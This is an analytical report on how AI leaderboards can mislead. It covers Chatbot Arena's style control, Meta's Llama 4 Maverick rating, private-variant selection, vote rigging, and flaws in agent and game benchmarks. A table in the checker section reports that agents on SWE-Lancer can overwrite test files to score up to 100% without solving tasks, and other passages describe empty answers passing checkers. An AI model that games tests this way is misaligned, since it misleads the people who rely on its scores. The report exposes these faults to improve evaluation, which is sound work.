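Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time instead of 50%, an advantage of about 43 rating points. When the operators left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

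The adjustment moved some models a long way in August 2024. Tied models share a rank in this table.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

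Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. Explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and LMSYS acknowledged that the method can't separate the two effects. The method also doesn't adjust for tone, flattery or emoji. The operators seem to have made style control the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, because that month they announced an exception for the web-search leaderboard, where style had different effects.

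### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025. The launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The rating put that version in second place. People who tried the released model elsewhere found that it performed quite differently.

The operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which showed that it tended to give longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. They also added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

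Yet style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions. The rest may come from qualities the method does not measure, such as friendliness. The ranks also exaggerate the gap, since many of the models ranked between the two versions had nearly equal ratings.

Meta had disclosed that the ranked version was experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied training on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on early problems with the software that ran the model. Those problems may have been real, but Meta still advertised the rating of one model while releasing another. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told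 the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The released Maverick did respectably on some other tests. It initially scored 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, one behind GPT-4o. But on a test of understanding long stories, it scored only 28.1% at 120,000 tokens (pieces of words), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Arena's votes could hardly have revealed this weakness, because Arena limits the length of prompts.

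### The best of 27 variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested many other versions on the site before the launch. The team includes university researchers and staff of Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on Arena. Their audit covers two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, mostly from records that the operators had released. Those records leave out private variants, which are unreleased models that developers test under code names.

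To find the private variants, the team wrote a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked both models who they were. The question made the vote invalid, so the 5,864 battles did not affect the ratings. If a model consistently named a company, the team attributed it to that company. They counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, plus 16 more from Meta on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them and the team could not identify 14 of the variants.

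A developer received the score of each variant and could then publish only the best one. This inflates the published rating even if all the variants are equally good, because the one that comes out on top has probably been lucky. The size of the effect depends on how precise the ratings are. With v votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√v. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is roughly

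347 / √v

or 11 points for 1,000 votes. If 27 equally good variants have independent errors, the highest rating will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high, or about 22 points.

| Equally good variants | Average excess, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
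| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tested the smallest case, two submissions, by entering the same Cohere model under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied to the audit that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting that noise.

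The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If this means 3,000 votes per variant, the estimate is close to the 14 points in the table, which is slightly too high because it ignores ties.

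The larger figures are possible only if voters actually prefer some variants to others. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant has 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 would then score about 46 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points would be luck, and the other 35 would persist with new voters. Arena considers the persistent part a benefit because it helps developers find their best models.

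Selecting the top-scoring variant benefits everyone if that variant gives more accurate answers. But if a company tries 27 tones of voice, it may find only the tone that Arena's visitors like best. A Kaggle entrant who tunes to the public score is still ranked on a private one at the end, whereas on Arena the same crowd helps choose the variant and then ranks it. New votes remove the effect of luck on the selected variant's score, but they don't show whether its advantage extends beyond that crowd. The scores of Meta's 27 variants are not public, so nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much of Llama 4's result came from luck and how much from a real advantage with voters.

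Singh and colleagues also alleged that only favoured companies knew they could test many variants at once. They found no private variants from academic laboratories, and Cohere learned of the practice only when it asked Arena's operators about something else. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many models as the site could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear on this point.

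### Unequal sampling and Arena data

Each battle gives a developer a real user's question and often a vote on the answer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all such data and Google 19.2%. By their estimates, 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Private variants add to a company's share. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

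Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% in its own statistics and that the audit had left many of them out. The dispute seems to be mostly about which models to call open. The audit's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The much lower number Arena objected to covers only the fully open-source models.

The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in 34% of all battles, compared with 22% for xAI and 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies happen to have several of them.

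An earlier paper by the operators had proposed choosing pairs by how much one more vote would reduce uncertainty. For a pair with n votes, whose results have a standard deviation of s, the priority is

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

so a pair with 100 votes would come up about 30 times as often as an equally variable pair with 1,000. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the site used this rule. Extra battles do not in themselves raise a rating, but they make it more precise and give the developer more data to train on.

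To find out how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Training examples from Arena | Won on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
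|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the reported 112% relative gain. By the Elo formula, it equals about 200 points, far more than chance would add from picking the best of 27. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it is highly specific to Arena. That conclusion is a little too strong, because practice at answering open questions need not improve factual knowledge. A better test would have used open questions from people who do not visit the site.

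Arena pointed out that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the 112% does not apply to its leaderboard. The team chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation was measured among ordinary models and might not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but weak evidence of how many rating points a company would gain. Some questions do recur on Arena, where 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

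The mix of questions also changes over time, which affects models that no longer take part. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the operators had listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the second kind became common changed the order of the others. A model that is good at Russian might be rated too low if it left before many Russian speakers arrived.

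### Dishonest votes and near-ties

Anyone can vote, so people can try to push a chosen model up the list. They first have to recognise its answers, and research cited by Singh and colleagues shows that this can be done cheaply. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* studies how added votes can then raise a model's position. Careless votes are also a problem. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used 55,000 published votes to test how arbitrary votes would shift the rankings of three models, and criticised the site's safeguards for focusing on bots instead of the quality of people's votes.

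If a model has won half of 3,000 battles, winning 30 more raises its rating by about 3 points. Neighbours on the leaderboard are often much less than 50 points apart, so even a gain this small can change a model's rank.

Honest votes can be just as decisive. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* looks for the votes whose removal would change the order most. If two models have 3,000 votes each and are 1 point apart, removing five battles in which the leader beat the runner-up is enough to reverse their order, because each removal lowers the leader's rating and raises the runner-up's. A 1-point lead is well within the margin of error, so the reversal does not mean that the votes were bad. A reader who checked Arena's range of ranks would treat the two models as tied.

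The operators have added filters that limit how often the same popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and that discard conversations in which a user tries to find out a model's name, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025 they have also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, partly to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. An attacker who votes normally most of the time would presumably be harder to catch.

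Some biases arise without bad intent. In 2026 the operators began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. They found that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May they added both effects to the Bradley–Terry fit, in the same way as style control.

### The rules in late 2026

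Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants, as long as the site has room, and withdraw them. Arena sends the results and conversations to the developer but does not publish the scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for publication of every score and a strict limit of perhaps three variants at a time.

Other rules are tighter than in 2025. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the score will be published. A developer that wants a rating published shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, the operators remove the rating until they have tested that version. This rule addresses what happened with Llama 4 Maverick. Retired models now appear on a public list, and public models are normally equally likely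 to be selected for battles, though new and leading ones can still be selected more often.

If a model was tested privately before release, its rating is labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. The operators had first planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. Readers can see from the label that a rating may be too high because of luck, but new votes remove this bias only gradually if the old ones still count. If a model was the best of 27 after 3,000 votes and its rating was 13 points too high as a result, the excess would shrink to about 6 points after another 3,000 votes. Leaving out the earlier votes would remove the bias at once. The operators did something similar in July 2026, when they recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's ratings using only votes from July 1 onwards.

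Arena states that its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting may correct for unequal sampling, but it cannot correct for a developer's choice of which variant to release or for the preferences of Arena's visitors.

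## Agent benchmarks: one success rate for many abilities

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, for example by running code, searching a database or clicking through a website. Most agent leaderboards give all agents the same tasks and rank them by the share they complete. This is the total-score rule with tasks in place of opponents, so the choice of tasks affects the rankings much as the choice of entrants does in a round robin.

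### How an agent gets its score

τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, works as follows for its 50 airline tasks:

1. A simulated customer asks for something, such as a change of flight.
2. The agent's software, called the scaffold, sends the model the conversation and a list of tools for reading and changing the airline's database. It carries out the actions that the model picks and sends back the results.
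3. When the conversation ends, a grading program carries out a reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with what the agent left behind.
4. The agent passes if the two match and its messages contain any information the task requires. The leaderboard reports the percentage of tasks it passes.

Coding benchmarks usually run tests instead. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source projects, and an agent solves one if its change to the code passes the benchmark's tests.

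The scaffold also contains the model's instructions and the rules for when to stop. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026), a leaderboard row therefore describes a whole configuration, and a better score need not mean a better model. OpenAI's o4-mini passed from 42.1% to 98.9% of the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, depending on which of four modes it ran in.

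### Accuracy at any cost

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy gives developers no reason to limit spending. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with example tests, and separate tests determine the score. The paper compared three elaborate agents with GPT-4 alone and with some simple ways of retrying. Of the three agents, LATS explores many alternative solutions, LDB debugs its code step by step, and Reflexion writes comments on a failed attempt before trying again.

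| Method | Correct | Cost for all problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| GPT-4, up to five tries with increasing randomness | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4, up to five tries | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Cheap model first, then dearer ones if it fails | 85.0% | $0.27 |

The retries stopped as soon as the code passed the example tests. They did as well as the best elaborate agent, while LATS cost 55 times as much and scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Papers on such agents had attributed the agents' gains to planning, reflection or debugging without checking whether plain retries would achieve the same. Elaborate methods may still help on harder problems, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

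Some leaderboards now list cost beside accuracy. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) introduced one, HAL, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and tested nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs, so spending more did not reliably improve results.

Some of the cost figures were also wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated them from HAL's published logs and found that the software had counted some model calls twice. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 showed double the true cost. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 appeared at $149.98 instead of $74.99. Because the error affected only some rows, it changed which agents looked like good value. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but had not recalculated the costs by early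 November 2026.

Even with correct costs, the best choice depends on how much success is worth. Huang scored four τ²-bench systems by their success rate minus λ times their cost per conversation in dollars. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when cost was ignored. o4-mini ranked first once λ passed 0.051, which means that saving a dollar per conversation outweighed about five percentage points of success.

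### One success or success every time

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a score called pass@k. A stricter score, pass^k, requires every attempt to succeed. If an agent has the same chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two scores move apart quickly, as these figures for five attempts show:

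| Success on one try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 86% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

On τ²-bench, Huang found that counting the best of four attempts raised the four systems' scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. This scoring makes sense when someone can check the agent's answers and discard the bad ones, as a programmer with good tests can. It is misleading for an agent that books flights, because the customer gets the result of the first attempt.

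The 59% in the table assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of passing each task. Another agent might always pass nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth. Both average 90% on a single try, so that average does not distinguish them, but the second agent passes 90% of tasks five times in a row. If attempts at a task are independent, uneven ability across tasks can only raise the consistency score for a given average, so 59% is the lowest score possible at a 90% average. The uneven agent may also be more useful, since people can learn which tasks not to give it.

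Measuring consistency takes repeated runs, which are expensive. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent through a selection of HAL's benchmarks costs a median of about $800. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work by typing commands, still has each agent attempt each of its 89 tasks five times.

Repeating a test costs less for ordinary questions, which the model answers in a single response without tools. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across both repeated tries and variants.

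Most of that drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time if its errors are independent. Models differed much more on the strict score. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart scored at least 98.5% when only the best attempts counted, but the least consistent one got 18.6% on the strict score.

These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions overall, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The exam does not test agents directly, but occasional errors like these could matter more for agents, which may have to get dozens of simple steps right to finish one task.

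### Scaffolds tuned to one benchmark

A fixed, public list of tasks lets developers build solutions to those tasks into the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues describe an example from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. An agent called STeP led its leaderboard in 2024, completing 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. STeP's developers had written instructions for particular kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, STeP opened a Reddit user's profile by adding "/user/" and the name to the site's address.

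This is a narrow strategy, and it would stop working if the site changed how it forms addresses. STeP's developers aimed to combine ready-made instructions for tasks known in advance. Their design suits that aim, which differs from WebArena's. But a company choosing an agent for other websites could easily misread the score. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do far worse on unfamiliar sites but did not test this.

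Held-out tasks would make such tuning less useful, but how they must differ from the public tasks depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. New questions of the same type are enough to test a narrow skill, but testing general web browsing requires new kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues found that only five of 17 agent benchmarks had suitable held-out material or planned to add it. Of the eight that covered a whole field, such as web browsing, only one did.

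HAL seemed to measure directly how much tuning a scaffold to a benchmark raises the score. It ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve reading or changing the database, the general scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower than the other, and it did worse with eight of the nine models.

Liu traced this gap to the grading. τ-bench's grading program runs only after the agent transfers the customer to a person or the simulated customer sends a signal to stop. The general scaffold typically sent a closing message and quit, often before either had happened. The program therefore graded 51% of the general scaffold's conversations, against 98% of the specialised scaffold's, and HAL recorded the ungraded ones as failures. When Liu graded those conversations by the same rule, the general scaffold's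 score rose from 30% to 43% and the two scaffolds tied overall.

The tie does not prove that the two agents serve customers equally well. Most of the extra passes came on tasks that only require looking something up, where τ-bench passes any conversation that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require changing the database, the general scaffold's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Still, the original 13-point gap is no longer good evidence that a general agent has to be much less accurate than a specialised one.

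### Checkers that pass empty or wrong answers

τ-bench's rule is most lenient when a customer asks for something the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses would pass 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

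The team assessed ten popular benchmarks against two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the checker correctly identifies whether the agent succeeded. Seven benchmarks fell short on task validity and seven on outcome validity. The table lists some of the faults and how much they shifted scores.

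| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | agents can overwrite the test files | up to 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline | doing nothing passes when a request is impossible | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | the checker ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
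| OSWorld, browser tasks | websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

Faults in a benchmark can change the ranking because some agents benefit from them more often than others. Zhu and colleagues cite work on SWE-bench Verified which found that some incorrect code passes the tests, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

Audits in 2026 found similar faults. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty submission scored 0.645 out of 1 on ComtradeBench as released, though it found no such problem in the parts of two other benchmarks that it checked. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) made five comparisons of scores with and without a shortcut, and the shortcut greatly inflated the score in all of them. In one, an empty submission received full marks. The study looked for cases where a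 shortcut existed, so these figures do not show how much a typical score is inflated.

Checkers also reject good work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed suspect tasks from five benchmarks, and the average score rose on all of them. Huang compared two automatic checkers with expert judgments of 1,302 attempts at web tasks. The rule-based checker failed 42% of the attempts that experts passed, and the language-model judge passed 18% of the attempts that experts failed. The experts' verdicts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, but the language-model judge's verdicts ranked GPT-4o first.

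Correcting a checker can also change the ranking. When τ²-bench fixed the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries, without rerunning any agents. Liu recommends publishing a before-and-after table with each correction, as τ²-bench did for banking, and listing the fraction of attempts that the checker graded. With the label "accuracy 30%, graded 51%", readers would have seen the problem with HAL's airline results immediately.

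### Whether close ranks identify a better agent

Even with a perfect checker, a few hundred tasks may be too few to separate agents with similar scores. Two of the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a difference of two problems in 500. Huang tested whether gaps like this support a winner, using a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

1. Decide which mix of tasks the comparison should represent. For SWE-bench, Huang gave each of the 12 projects equal weight, although some supply many more problems than others.
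2. Check that both agents attempted tasks from every part of that mix.
3. Draw new sets of tasks at random from the existing ones many times, and recalculate the gap each time. This gives a range of plausible values for the gap.
4. Name a winner only if the 95% range excludes zero and the gap is at least two percentage points.

Of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries, only five had a clear winner. In one more, the result depended on how much weight each project received, and the other 39 were too close to call. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

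This is partly because equal weighting counts a project with few problems as much as one with many, which makes the averages less precise. One leading entry had a reweighted score of 76.8%, plus or minus about seven points. A plain average over 500 problems at that level has a margin of only about 3.6 points, so more pairs might have a clear winner if the aim were only to predict results on the same mix of projects. But reweighting moved one entry's score by 12 points, which suggests that some agents' scores depend a good deal on the mix.

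Closely ranked agents were sometimes easier to tell apart on other tasks. Among four agents tested on a set of web tasks, four of the six pairs had a clear winner. SWE-bench rankings can still separate strong agents from weak ones, but they are poor evidence for choosing between the agents in first and fifth place.

### Predicting performance on new tasks

A precise ranking of agents is of little use if their order changes on other tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging leaderboards by their predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it.

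The main evidence comes from a 149-team contest on AssetOpsBench, which tests agents on industrial maintenance. For planning, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69, though hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out plans, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13, but with so few teams, the plausible range runs from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is more certain and fairly encouraging. The planning correlation might have been higher if many teams had not been tied on public scores, which took only eight different values.

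Patel and colleagues suggest three tests, each a bigger departure from the original tasks:

- Held-out tasks of the same kinds.
- A new category, for example ranking agents on cooling equipment and compressors, then testing them on hydraulic pumps.
- The same tasks with changes that should not matter, such as different wording, renamed machines, shifted dates or irrelevant details.

They cite results from a related benchmark which suggest that the last two tests can be demanding. Agents' success rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer language of machine operators. The drop on motors could just mean that motors are harder. The drop after rewording is better evidence of brittleness, unless the vaguer requests also left out information the agents needed. Neither drop shows whether the agents' ranking changed, which is what predictive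 validity measures.

The correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it cannot rank individual agents. For that, the paper proposes the score

α × M − β × S − γ × Q

where M is the agent's average on the benchmark, S is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and Q is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ are not yet fixed. The last term would behave oddly with pass-or-fail tasks. An agent that passes 60% of them has a spread of 1, while one that passes 10% has a spread of 0, so the penalty would fall on the better agent.

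The paper also lists results that would refute its position, which is unusual and useful, but some of the thresholds are easy to meet. One condition is that rankings on the benchmark and on new tasks correlate below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. Random variation alone could produce correlations that low among closely matched agents. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the result with the correlation between two runs on the same tasks.

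Another condition compares the top ten agents under the new score with the top ten under the ordinary average. The number of agents on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, should be below 0.85. Lists that differ by a single agent already meet this condition, because 9/11 is about 0.82. Patel and colleagues have designed the experiment but not run it, and they have no data yet on whether any of these rankings predict how agents perform in real industrial use.

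## Language models in game tournaments

Language models also compete against one another in games, either by choosing each move themselves or by writing programs that play for them. Models choose the moves in Game Arena, which Kaggle runs with Google DeepMind. It began with a short knockout chess tournament and now ranks models continuously across ten games. In CodeClash and AAArena, models write programs that play.

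### From a chess knockout to round robins

Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout for eight models. Matches lasted four games, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final.

Each finalist had played only about a dozen games, against three opponents, which is too few to identify the best player reliably. Suppose one model wins 60% of its games against every other entrant and never draws. It wins a four-game match 48% of the time and ties it 35% of the time. If one extra game breaks each tie, it wins 68% of its matches but wins three in a row only 32% of the time.

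The 4–0 final is somewhat better evidence about those two models, since equal players who never draw would produce a sweep only one time in eight. o3 also came out ahead in a larger test, a round robin among ten models with 40 chess games per pair, reported in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Its rating was 236 points above Grok 4's, which implies a score of about 80% in games between them. But the knockout gave almost no evidence about how the four models that lost in the first round ranked against each other. Game Arena still uses brackets for public events, while the paper bases all its analysis on round robins.

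Even a long round robin can fail to establish which model is strongest. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess tournament in which each of 18 models played 680 games. The top two finished 7 points apart, but the 95% range for that gap ran from 62 points in the second model's favour to 67 in the first's.

The models' rankings changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and at Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to mislead the other players, but it came eighth of ten at two-player no-limit poker, losing 15 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 won the poker event, with a winning record against every opponent, but came fourth at chess.

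The poker ranking used total winnings, and one weak entrant again had a large influence. Grok 4 came third with 27 big blinds per 100 hands, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its most one-sided result was against last-placed GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini's losses added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to each opponent's score. Grok 4 finished 9.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, so those losses may have decided third place.

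### Ten games in one ranking

By November 11, 2026, Game Arena had ranked 39 models from 147,015 episodes. An episode is usually one game, but in poker it is a series of 100 hands. Five of the ten games are board games with no hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The others are poker, bargaining, Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves), and two team games, Word Association and the Coin Game.

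Plomecka and colleagues fit one Bradley–Terry rating per model to the results from all the games. They weight each result by 1/N, where N is the number of results for that game, so every game has the same total weight. Without this weighting, poker would count more than three times as much as chess because it had 29,932 episodes and chess had 8,838.

Equal weighting has its own bias, because similar games can count the same skill more than once. A model that is good at board games benefits from having five of them in the set. The team tried six other ways of combining the results to see how much such choices matter. The table shows how many of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and the most places any model moved.

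| Alternative rule | Pairs in a different order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each pair of models | 22 | 4 places |
| Equal weight for each category of game | 30 | 4 places |
| Average of predicted win rates in each game | 22 | 3 places |
| Average of actual win rates in each game | 31 | 4 places |
| Average rank in each game | 23 | 4 places |
| All episodes pooled without weights | 20 | 5 places |

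The same four models led under every rule except equal weight for each category, which put GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth. Leaving out any one game didn't change the top four either. The ranking is thus fairly robust to different ways of averaging, but all six alternative rules are averages of some kind. None involves a run-off or a test of whether the leader beats each rival head to head.

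The overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest rating of all 39 models at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game about completing squares, even though it used more tokens per turn than any other model. Its overall rating is 68 points above Claude Fable 5.2's, which implies that it should win 60% of their games. At Dots and Boxes, it is rated 907 points below Fable 5.2, which implies that it should win about one game in 200.

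The overall ranking is also incomplete at the top, because its three leading models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, had not played poker, the game in which the earlier chess leader did badly. Plomecka and colleagues found that the 26 models with results in all ten games keep nearly the same order when ranked on their own. This is reassuring about those 26, but it doesn't show how the top three would do at poker.

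Two models can also reach the same rating in very different ways. In the system's first release, with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. These are the results of their 378 matches against each other:

| Game | Won by Opus 5 | Drawn | Won by Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
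| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Opus 5 won 170 matches and Sol won 169, but more than half of the matches were poker. Weighting the nine games equally and counting a draw as half a win gives Opus 5 a score of 59%. Someone looking for a good negotiator or chess player could not use either figure to choose between the models.

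By November the gap in their overall ratings had grown from 4 points to 26, although neither entry had changed. Sixteen new models had joined, and eight others had returned with updated software for connecting them to the games. One of those eight, Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 101 points.

### Stopping when the order seems settled

Playing every pair of models the full number of times would have taken 384,200 episodes and cost $3.8 million. Game Arena saved about 62% of both with a scheduler that stops testing pairs whose order seems clear. The scheduler works separately in each game:

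1. It fits a Bradley–Terry rating to each model from all completed results in that game.
2. For each pair, it divides the difference between their ratings by the standard error of that difference. It converts the result into a confidence between 50% and 100% that the higher-rated model really is stronger.
3. If the confidence is 95% or less, the pair keeps its full target, typically 20 episodes in each playing order.
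4. Above 95%, the scheduler multiplies the target by 1 − x³, where x rises from 0 at 95% confidence to 1 at 100%.

The scheduler lowers a target of 100 only to 99 at 96% confidence, but to 78 at 98% and to 48 at 99%. It refits the ratings every few minutes and can resume play between a pair if the confidence drops. In practice, pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their full allotment, and pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%.

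Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on the recorded games of the 18-model chess tournament. It needed 1,462 of the 6,120 games and put 98.9% of pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly put 97.9% in that order. The scheduler always produced the same top five, while the even spread did so only 54.5% of the time.

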